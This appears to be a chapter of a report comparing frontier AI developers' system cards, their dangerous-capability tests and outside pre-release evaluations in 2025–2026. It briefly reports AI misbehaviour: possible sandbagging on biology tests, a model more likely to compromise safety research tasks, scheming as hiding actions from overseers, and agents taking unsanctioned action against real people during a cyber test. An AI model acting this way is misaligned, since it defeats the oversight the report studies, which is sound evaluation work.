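OpenAI followed a similar sequence with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get it "in the coming days". OpenAI published the system card on 3 September and revised it on 9 September. An early card mattered more than usual because GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework.

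### When a new mode counts as a new model

Developers now often sell a slower, stronger setting of a model alongside the standard one. On 8 April, Meta also announced a Contemplating mode for Muse Spark, in which several copies of the model reason in parallel. Meta reported that the mode brought "significant capability improvements" on hard tasks, including a score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, and said that it would roll out gradually. Meta's separate *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June, 56 days after the announcement. The word "gradually" does not establish when the first users got the mode, so the lag between release and report could be anywhere from zero to 56 days.

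GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computation. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the additional computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

Counting the days between a model's release and its system card would favor OpenAI, because a model covered by another model's card cannot be late. Meta, by contrast, published a separate report for its mode and concluded that the mode might amplify existing abilities without introducing new kinds of risk. It is hard to be confident of such a finding without running the tests. OpenAI's approach of relying on an existing card saves work and is probably fine when the extra computation adds little. It is weakest for a model just under a threshold, because a modest boost could push it over.

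Release may also be the wrong starting point for some dangers. The risk that a model could speed up AI research or sabotage it begins when the company's own staff start using the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for OpenAI's November models, noted that the company had been using both models internally, under controls similar to those for outside customers. The review appeared on 21 November, so the card was out by then. A lag counted from internal use would be longer than any in the table, but outsiders can rarely calculate it. The Future of Life Institute limits its assessment of dangerous-capability tests to external releases because companies disclose too little about internal ones.

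### What a same-day card shows

A system card published on release day is good evidence that the developer had finished the tests in it by then. Nobody could establish this about Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. A late card leaves the timing uncertain, even when the company says that it tested beforehand.

Publishing a system card early also lets people read it before a model is unexpectedly withdrawn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, and suspended access three days later after an export-control directive from the US government. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the card, records that the card stayed online during the suspension. If Anthropic had taken as long to publish it as OpenAI did with Deep Research, the public could not have read about the model's dangers until more than two weeks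 after losing access.

System cards published on the day of a model's release do contain mistakes. Within two days, Anthropic added a list of corrections to its card for Fable 5, *System Card* (2026). It had put the wrong model's name on several figures, misdescribed one result and left out an outside group's contribution to a virology test. Another correction concerns the card's description of safeguards for AI development, so the changes were slightly more than proofreading. These problems seem minor compared with the benefit of having all 319 pages on the first day. It helps that Anthropic listed its changes, which Google mostly had not done with its Gemini 2.5 Pro cards.

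Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives its publication date as "February 2026", without a day. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turned 28 AI models' cards into trading cards, also dates the model to February. The card may well have come out with the model, and Google could have made that clear by including the day.

### Long cards and borrowed evidence

A report's total page count is a rough guide to how much a developer says about severe dangers. Meta's report on Muse Spark has 156 pages, about twice as many as the 79 in OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6, but Meta devotes about 56 pages to catastrophic risks, compared with about 48 in the corresponding chapter of OpenAI's card. Much of the rest of Meta's report covers matters such as the model's personality, its displays of emotion and how it interacts with other chatbots, which do not help readers judge whether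 the model could assist with a weapon.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the same imbalance in a larger sample of 100 model cards. Among a set of standard topics, more than 90% of the cards covered the technical ones, but often fewer than half covered those most relevant to safety.

Very short system cards limit how much evidence a developer can present. For dangerous-capability results, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index cites more than 35 pages of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, but only pages 2 to 4 of xAI's card for Grok 4.1. Three pages can list scores, but they leave little room to explain how the testers got them or why they should be reassuring.

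For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Future of Life Institute cited only page 8 of the card. The card refers readers to an older document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (Frontier Safety Framework), for details of the evaluations. For example, the institute says the card's only information on elicitation is that Google tested the model in Deep Think mode, which gives it more time to reason. The information about software tools and multi-turn questioning comes from the older report.

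Google did test Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the card reports new findings, including stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro had, though still below the critical level. Referring to an older report for methods is sensible when the methods have not changed, and it avoids repetition, but readers must work out which statements in the older report still hold for the newer model. The institute also noted that Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of framework tests. To its credit, Google described those changes, but they mean that the version it tested in that round differed from the one it released. The institute reported no such changes for the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models it graded.

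Google's newer models raise the same issue. A July 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's safety page links to a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.5, even though Google had issued a new version of its framework on 17 April. The July copy cannot show whether Gemini 3.5 got its own report later, or what Google published with the Gemini 4 models in the autumn. If the Gemini 3 Pro report remained the main source for all of them, each new card would rely on evidence about a model further behind the one on sale.

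Anthropic also relies on earlier work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, notes that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This resembles the argument for leaving GPT-4.1 without a card, but Anthropic still published one, which states that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties, so readers can check whether the comparison holds. Fable 5's card was also only 45 days old.

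### Releases that have no lag

The log has no rows for non-adopters, so the count of four in six has no comparison group. It also has no row for xAI. These gaps are not evidence that the missing companies published late. Free Systems includes cards for xAI's Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, but it dates them only by month, so their lags can't be calculated in days. Even the month can be misleading. Free Systems places DeepSeek V4-Pro in August, but the Future of Life Institute had already graded a model it called V4 in July. The two may be different versions, or one may have been a preview, in which case DeepSeek's lag would depend on the definition of release, as OpenAI's does.

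The Future of Life Institute looked for dangerous-capability results in the documents for one flagship model from each of the four non-adopters. It found none for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. For Z.ai's GLM-5 it found one score on a public cybersecurity benchmark, which it did not regard as risk assessment. On this evidence, none of the four had published results by mid-2026 to which the last date in the log could apply. All five adopters in the index had published at least some.

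If an average lag includes only models that have a card, a developer can improve its average by not publishing cards for its awkward releases. Statisticians handle this by counting the time elapsed so far as the minimum wait for an event that has not yet happened. On that basis, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released on 14 April 2025 without a card, had a lag of at least 600 days by 5 December 2026. Leaving it out would understate OpenAI's average lag.

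## Which dangerous capabilities developers report testing

By mid-2026, developers with a safety framework reported tests for nearly all the main catastrophic dangers, and developers without one reported almost none. The best evidence is a set of grading sheets from the Future of Life Institute, which cover one flagship model from each of the nine developers. The table summarizes what the sheets record on five dangers. Scheming means a model hides what it is doing from the people overseeing it. Manipulation means using a model to change people's beliefs or behavior in underhanded ways.

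| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Scheming | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong safeguards needed; below the threshold for novel weapons | Tested; framework sets no threshold | Below threshold | Risk "very low" | Two scenarios tested |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical | Below High | Tested; no formal threshold | None |
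| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert | Alert reached, below critical level | Below alert | Below alert | Below alert |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate | Moderate or lower | Rated together with AI research | None |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Benchmarks, no rating | Benchmarks, no rating | None | Benchmarks, no rating | Covered with scheming |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | None | None | None |
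| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One public benchmark | None | None | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None | None | None |
| Mistral, Large 3 | None | None | None | None | None |

The five adopters reported something in 22 of their 25 cells, while the four non-adopters reported no risk tests in any of their 20. Z.ai's GLM-5 had a single benchmark score, 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real open-source software, but this was not part of a risk assessment. The institute also recorded that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety tests, but it found no details of those tests.

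The adopters' reports differ considerably. xAI reported no tests of whether Grok 4.1 could speed up AI research, one of the three most common threat models in companies' frameworks, and did not assign the model a risk tier for any danger. Coverage of manipulation is the least consistent. OpenAI rated Deep Research for persuasion in February 2025, when its framework still tracked that danger, but the institute found nothing on manipulation in the card for GPT-5.5. Frameworks seem to influence which tests developers report, so a developer that drops a danger from its framework may also drop it from its system cards.

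The table's grade for xAI is based on a card from November 2025, which xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had replaced in April. The newer card has separate sections on cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The card for Grok 4.6, which Campsie and colleagues call the first extensive one for any Grok model, adds tests of the model doing biology work as an agent. That card's list of safety domains still does not include AI research.

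### What a reader needs in order to interpret a result

A developer that reports testing for a dangerous capability may have done weeks of expert work or given the model a single multiple-choice quiz. To help readers tell the difference, McCaslin, Alaga et al. (2025) proposed a standard for reporting these tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They cite the reporting guidelines for clinical trials as a precedent. STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI research. It assesses how well a report explains a test, so a report can do well on it even if the test itself is bad.

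The criteria fall into six groups. The table applies them to Cybench, a test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 that uses a public set of capture-the-flag hacking puzzles. The description of the test comes from the Future of Life Institute's sheets.

| STREAM asks for | Claude Opus 4.7 on Cybench |
|---|---|
| The threat, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out | Hacking skill in general; no result would cross a threshold, because the framework sets none for cyber |
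| The number and type of questions, and how the testers scored them | 35 puzzles |
| The model version, active safeguards and elicitation | Extended thinking off, default settings, a tool for reasoning between steps |
| Average scores, uncertainty and number of runs | 96% on the first attempt, from ten trials per puzzle |
| Human performance, or another comparison and the reason for it | No human baseline in the sheets |
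| The conclusion, the evidence for it and what would have changed it | Cyber abilities "roughly similar" to those of Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic explained fairly well how this test works, but the result is little help in judging danger. At 96%, a model slightly better than Opus 4.7 would score almost the same as one far better. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models solve nearly all puzzles of this type and said it was looking for new measures.

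Anthropic also ran harder tests, including one in which the model made five attempts to exploit each of 50 categories of crash in part of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, though much less often than the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. "Roughly similar" understates the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 on this test. The other cyber evidence may well support that description, but a reader would want to know how Anthropic weighed this result against the flat scores on another test.

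Four of STREAM's criteria matter most for judging whether a model is dangerous: how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, how well skilled people do on the same test, what score would have caused concern, and what the developer did as a result. Developers sometimes object that such details could help an attacker. STREAM suggests that they leave the sensitive parts out of the card, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the card.

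### How hard the testers tried

Small choices in elicitation, such as how many attempts a model gets, can change its score a lot. OpenAI counted a hacking puzzle as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded in any of 12 attempts, a measure known as pass@12. Anthropic's 96% is a pass@1 score, the success rate on a single attempt. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle each time and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@12 is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. Meta reported everything from pass@1 to pass@30 for Muse Spark on Cybench and let the model submit up to 100 answers per puzzle. Reporting a range is the most useful approach, because the relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone probing a bank's network may get only one try before the defenders notice, while someone looking for bugs in downloaded software can try many times.

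Refusals also lower scores. The institute's sheets record that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI used or supplied versions with refusals removed or reduced for at least some dangerous-capability tests. xAI's short card compares well with the others on this point. The elicitation methods listed for Google include extra reasoning time, software tools and multi-turn questioning, but no version with refusals removed or reduced.

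Models don't always score highest on tests of dangerous capabilities when they reason for longest. In the card for its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". But Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's cyber tests in Deep Think mode than without it, which Google found by running the tests both ways. For most other dangers, Google's sheets list only Deep Think mode, so Google may have missed higher scores without it.

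Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on an isolated cluster where Muse Spark had no external tools, and described the results as a lower bound. Muse Spark still met the "high risk" threshold, so the lack of tools does not undermine that finding. If it had fallen short, the lack of tools would have been a serious weakness in the test, because the model might have met the threshold with them.

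A newer problem is that a model may underperform on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra disclosed that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz noted that its scores also fell slightly on the biology tests relevant to the High threshold, and raised sandbagging as a possible worry. The drop could equally be noise or a side effect of training for other skills. Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in Gemini in every risk area, and its staff also read transcripts in two of them.

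### Human baselines in the biology tests

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.5 have unusually specific human comparisons. One test consists of 108 short-answer questions about laboratory protocols, which OpenAI also gave to 19 people with PhDs. Another, TroubleshootingBench, asks three questions about each of 52 protocols that experts had written down from their own work. Twelve people with PhDs took it, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, so a model that got half the questions right would have beaten most of them. With such a small group, one or two different recruits could noticeably change the 80th percentile.

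OpenAI also tested abilities that would be more useful to an expert trying to design something new. GPT-5.5 had to pick out proteins that bind to a given target and design DNA sequences in competition with a specialized program. It exceeded the human baselines on some knowledge tests, but on the design and laboratory tasks most relevant to a Critical rating, it scored below thresholds OpenAI had set beforehand. OpenAI therefore rated it High. An outsider can see how the scores led to that rating and which result would have changed it.

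Anthropic relied more on expert opinion for Opus 4.7. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get the model to help them with known weapons. They found it good at drawing together published research, but overconfident about whether its proposed steps would work and weak at tasks that needed a new approach. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known weapons, and applied strong safeguards anyway.

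By September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

xAI also gave human baselines for Grok 4.1, but drew much less from them. Its tests covered general biology knowledge, faulty laboratory protocols, scientific papers, gene cloning and dual-use chemistry. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the testing as largely similar to that for Grok 4, and the results were broadly similar too. Similarity to earlier or rival models is reassuring only if those models are safe without special protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all decided that their 2026 flagships needed such protection for biology. xAI's comparison could therefore be read as a warning, and without a risk tier, the card does not settle which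 reading is right.

Anthropic, Google and xAI all used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Anthropic's version included images, while xAI used only the text questions.

### Thresholds and judgment in AI research

The clearest contrast between developers is in how they decide whether a model could automate AI research. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a set of tasks based largely on its own work:

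- contributing code to a large internal repository, with hidden tests to check it
- competing in 30 past machine-learning contests, where a bronze medal counted as success
- finding the causes of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, plus six tasks on detecting misaligned behavior
- solving 20 problems, each of which had held up senior staff for at least a day.

GPT-5.5 was only modestly better than its predecessor on these tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model had no "plausible chance" of reaching the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

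Anthropic ran task-based tests on Opus 4.7 too, including writing fast code for AI chips and training a language model, but it did not use them to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold. Instead, it used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, to check whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the speed of progress. It also relied on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework, on whether the model was close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The officer drew on conversations with employees and observations of how they used the model.

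Anthropic wants to know whether the model can do its researchers' jobs, and asking the researchers is a fairly direct way to find out. Benchmarks stop measuring improvement once models score near the maximum, and a company that uses its model every day can see failures that no benchmark would reveal. But outsiders cannot check the researchers' answers, and the researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI's internal tasks have some of the same weakness, since nobody else has the 20 problems, though readers can compare the scores of successive models.

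Rapid progress has since made both companies' verdicts harder to maintain. In July, OpenAI found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for AI self-improvement. In November, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, the first time it had released a model rated High in this category outside the company. This sequence shows why STREAM asks developers to predict how their next models will do on each test. Someone reading GPT-5.5's card in the spring would have had little reason to expect a High rating before the end of the year.

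Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about each of its models through the summer. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, it stated that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company replaced fairly simple statements with more detailed ones. The added detail should make the thresholds easier to apply, but changing them between models makes the conclusions about those models harder to compare.

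Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic decided that the model did not trigger the provisions on automated AI research in the company's framework, and Mowshowitz objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The 1.9 figure is close to the doubling Anthropic had looked for with Opus 4.7, although the two may not measure the same thing.

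On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A forecast is a legitimate reason to act early, but readers could not have worked it out from the test scores in a system card.

Google's approach is closer to OpenAI's. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of AI research tasks that each take a human several hours, and left out the other two because they need internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro, but its average remained below the alert threshold. Google disclosed the omission only in the older Gemini 3 Pro report.

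### When a cyber result leads to action

The same hacking ability can have different consequences at different companies. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could break into 15 simulated networks from start to finish. It also tested the model on 34 known web vulnerabilities without access to the source code, and on widely used software that had been hardened against attack by its makers. GPT-5.5 was clearly better than earlier models at vulnerability research, but it could not build a complete working attack on a hardened target by itself. OpenAI gave this inability as its reason for rating the model High rather than Critical.

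By September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's account of its preparations, the company had announced before the launch that only a group of testers would initially get access for advanced cyber work.

Outsiders can learn less from Google's alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set one off in March 2025. Google has since added harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Readers can infer from a repeated alert that the model is somewhere in a wide range of capability, but they would need the scores to know where.

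Opus 4.7's card treats framework decisions as not applicable to cyber, so no cyber result could cross a threshold in Anthropic's framework. Mowshowitz found it odd that the August risk report also excluded cyber from its core threat models. Anthropic does address cyber risk outside the framework. It experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, gives Fable strong cyber safeguards, and limits Mythos to organizations that apply for access. These measures may work as well as OpenAI's restrictions, but Anthropic has not committed in advance to which test result would require them, so readers cannot check its decisions against a commitment.

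Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in biology before safeguards because it could not rule out that the unprotected model would substantially contribute to one of the company's threat scenarios. This low bar for action is sensible when the possible harm is so large.

### Uplift trials

None of the nine developers reported an uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute graded, a significant gap among both adopters and non-adopters.

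Some developers reported uplift trials for earlier models. Anthropic ran two on Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether the model could act as a creative expert biologist. In the other, people with PhD-level expertise worked out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic still described uplift trials as part of its general process but relied on red-teaming, long tasks and automated tests.

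Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomized trial with novices in a physical laboratory. Some had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the control group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped fund it. Google cited preliminary results in its Gemini 3 Pro report, so the evidence behind Gemini 3.1 Pro includes an uplift trial on a considerably older model. The institute found no mention of a randomized uplift trial from OpenAI since GPT-5's card.

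The most likely reason for testing an older model is that recruiting people, training them and waiting for experiments takes far longer than running a benchmark, and the leading developers now release a new model every few months. Still, such a trial can only set a minimum for how much a newer model would help. If Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices a lot, a stronger successor probably would too, but a finding that it helped only slightly would be little evidence about the successor.

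Google ran a controlled study with human participants to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to manipulate beliefs with that of a non-AI baseline. On the measure with the largest effect, the odds of the outcome were 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as with the baseline. This matched the result for Gemini 3 Pro and was below Google's alert threshold.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 describes a biology exercise that comes closer to an uplift trial than a benchmark does. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, expert teams used the model on scenarios including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in that scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days (120 hours, at eight hours a day), compared with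 16 hours with it. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days.

But these figures are estimates made without a control group, and people may well exaggerate how much a tool helped them. None of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is an important weakness. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but still wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. Readers cannot tell whether a feasibility score of 5, for example, would be alarming or routine.

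### Measuring completeness by machine

The *AI Transparency Atlas* scored public documentation for 50 models on a 100-point scale, for less than $3 in total. An automated system searched the web for information on each topic, and three language models labeled what it found as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, by majority vote. The scale gives 25 points to safety evaluations and 20 to critical risks, with the rest for topics such as training data and intended use.

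xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all scored around 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. It is surprising to see xAI level with Anthropic, given how much less it reported in the institute's sheets. The weights explain much of this. CBRN weapons and cyber risk are worth five points each, so a developer could ignore both and still score 90. Automated AI research, which xAI did not report testing, has no points at all. The scale measures how complete a model's documentation is in general, and dangerous-capability testing is a small part of that.

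The project gave each of the 50 models in its sample up to four points for information on deception, and together they lost 148 of the 200 available. They lost 124 of 200 for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety. The project separately examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 65% of these mentioned safety evaluation, though often only superficially.

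These figures are rough. For example, the paper describes its framework as having 23 subsections, but its table lists 36. Language models are also probably better at detecting whether a topic appears than at judging the quality of a test. An automated count is more useful for finding documents that omit a danger altogether than for comparing companies that all mention it.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

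In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued on the website AISafetyClaims.org that many evaluation reports did not support the conclusions companies drew from them. McCaslin and colleagues collected similar complaints that year. Some reports described a model as better than the average human without specifying which humans. Others gave results only for versions with safeguards, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Developers also altered public benchmarks without explaining how. OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model. The new version was harder and more realistic, but outsiders could not follow the change without good documentation.

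The best cards of 2026 address some of these complaints. GPT-5.5's card gives the number and qualifications of the people behind its biology baselines, and four of the five adopters now report using models with fewer refusals. OpenAI also keeps a change log for GPT-6 Astra's card, where it disclosed in September that it had updated some of the alignment tests. It also added the model's results on the new versions.

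*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four of Anthropic's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because they depended on private tests, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It also criticized Anthropic for placing bad news beneath a reassuring headline. The card disclosed, but did not emphasize, that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The analysis found comparable regressions in the documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about test questions that had leaked into training data.

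Reproducibility is a weakness of AI evaluation in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk, from 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as how the tester had configured the model, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results, the developers supplied none of these details and the outside groups supplied 16.6%.

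Independent replication is also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Dangerous-capability tests may be more reliable, since developers put more care into them. But these figures are a reason to be wary of any verdict that depends on a model scoring a few points below a threshold in a test only its developer has run.

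## Testing by outside evaluators before release

An outside evaluator can check some of the claims in a system card that readers would otherwise have to trust. The developer gives the evaluator access to an unreleased model, and the evaluator runs its own tests and reports the results. By mid-2026, four of the five developers with a safety framework had named at least one outside organization that tested their flagship model before release, while none of the four developers without a framework had.

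### Who the evaluators are

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the British institute, the two bodies jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment in late 2024.

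The other regular evaluators are private organizations with narrower specialties. METR studies whether models could automate AI research or escape human control. Apollo Research looks for scheming by models, SecureBio tests their abilities in biology, and Irregular tests their hacking abilities.

Outside evaluators mostly run their own tests on the model and much more rarely check the developer's tests. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent experts who had verified or assessed a developer's dangerous-capability evaluations, and found no mention of any for the nine flagship models it graded. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest, but they cover the company's periodic risk reports.

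### Who tested which flagship

The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, which combine the developers' documents with their answers to a survey. The last column shows whether the outside tests finished before the developer's own staff were using the model widely.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Subjects | Finished before broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
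| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, misaligned behavior | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Cyber, biology, scheming, sandbagging | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Cyber, biology, scheming, resistance to misuse | Yes |
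| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | – | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to Z.ai | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | – | – |

The number of outside evaluators a developer names is a poor guide to how much scrutiny its model received. Meta names the most, but Scale AI and Handshake AI tested how well Muse Spark resisted harmful requests and jailbreaks, not what it could do for someone who got past its defenses. Some of the biosecurity work was helping Meta model threats and design experiments, which is closer to consulting than to testing.

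Anthropic's list has only one name, and the UK institute's work on Opus 4.7 did not cover biology. Individual experts red-teamed the model on biological weapons, but the sheets list no outside organization that tested it in this area. This gap is notable because biology was where Anthropic found it hard to be confident that the model was below its threshold.

The UK institute is missing from Google's list for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two had announced a closer partnership in December 2025. It did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release either. Google gave no date for the institute's tests in the statement that Nolan reported in August 2025, so readers could easily have thought they took place before release.

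Only OpenAI and Meta disclosed whether outside testing finished before broad internal deployment; Anthropic and Google did not. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after broad internal deployment, while Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark finished before it. OpenAI deserves some credit for volunteering an unflattering fact.

Whether outside testing comes before or after internal use matters little for customer misuse, but it matters a great deal for scheming and automated AI research, where the risk begins with internal use. METR has begun to study this period directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

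### What access they get

Evaluators usually use an API to test a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during its development. OpenAI gave outside evaluators both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of GPT-5.5. This is better than supplying only early checkpoints, because later training can change a model's abilities.

OpenAI and Meta reported that the most access they gave evaluators was to a version of the model with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. Google reported only that it switched off the filters that operate while the model runs, so some low scores could reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic let the UK institute read Opus 4.7's full chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. OpenAI offers chain-of-thought access to evaluators who need it, and also gave the UK institute details of its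 safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a more demanding standard. Its examples of adequate access include access to a model's activations, the internal signals it produces while processing text. Activations could help an evaluator determine whether a model has recognized that it is being tested, which is hard to judge from its answers alone. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not report giving evaluators more than API access.

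All three also capped the number of queries, though at higher levels than for ordinary customers. Such caps can distort results. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising an agent's computation limit changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A low score under a tight cap may therefore be due more to the cap than to the model's limitations.

Giving outside evaluators access to models without safeguards carries risks. During a routine cyber test this year, the UK institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute published an incident report and later described changes to the security of its testing environment. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to be careful about who gets such models.

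### How long they have

Testing time became a public issue in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from several months. The same month, METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple agent software, and that more effort might bring out stronger performance.

Relations between METR and OpenAI seem to have improved by that summer. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called its evaluation of GPT-5 a big step forward. OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such answers can partly make up for a short test if they are truthful.

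In 2026, OpenAI and Google each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had received before deployment was between two and three weeks. Because this is a maximum, other evaluators may have had only a few days.

The UK institute, for example, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The model needed a median of 15.4 hours to break into the institute's simulated network, compared with 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator can run many attempts in parallel, but at the older model's pace, four days would allow only two attempts one after another. That leaves little time to study a surprising result, change the test and try again.

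GPT-5.6's launch was less abrupt because the US government had requested a 13-day limited preview. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether METR or any other evaluator used the preview for further testing. Staged release is still a promising way to give evaluators more time, since they can examine the finished model while relatively few people have it.

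### Who pays and who may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and gives them credits to run its models. The company reported that METR and the two government institutes had no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It lists Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as having no governance ties, but does not list them as free of financial ties or material commercial dependency.

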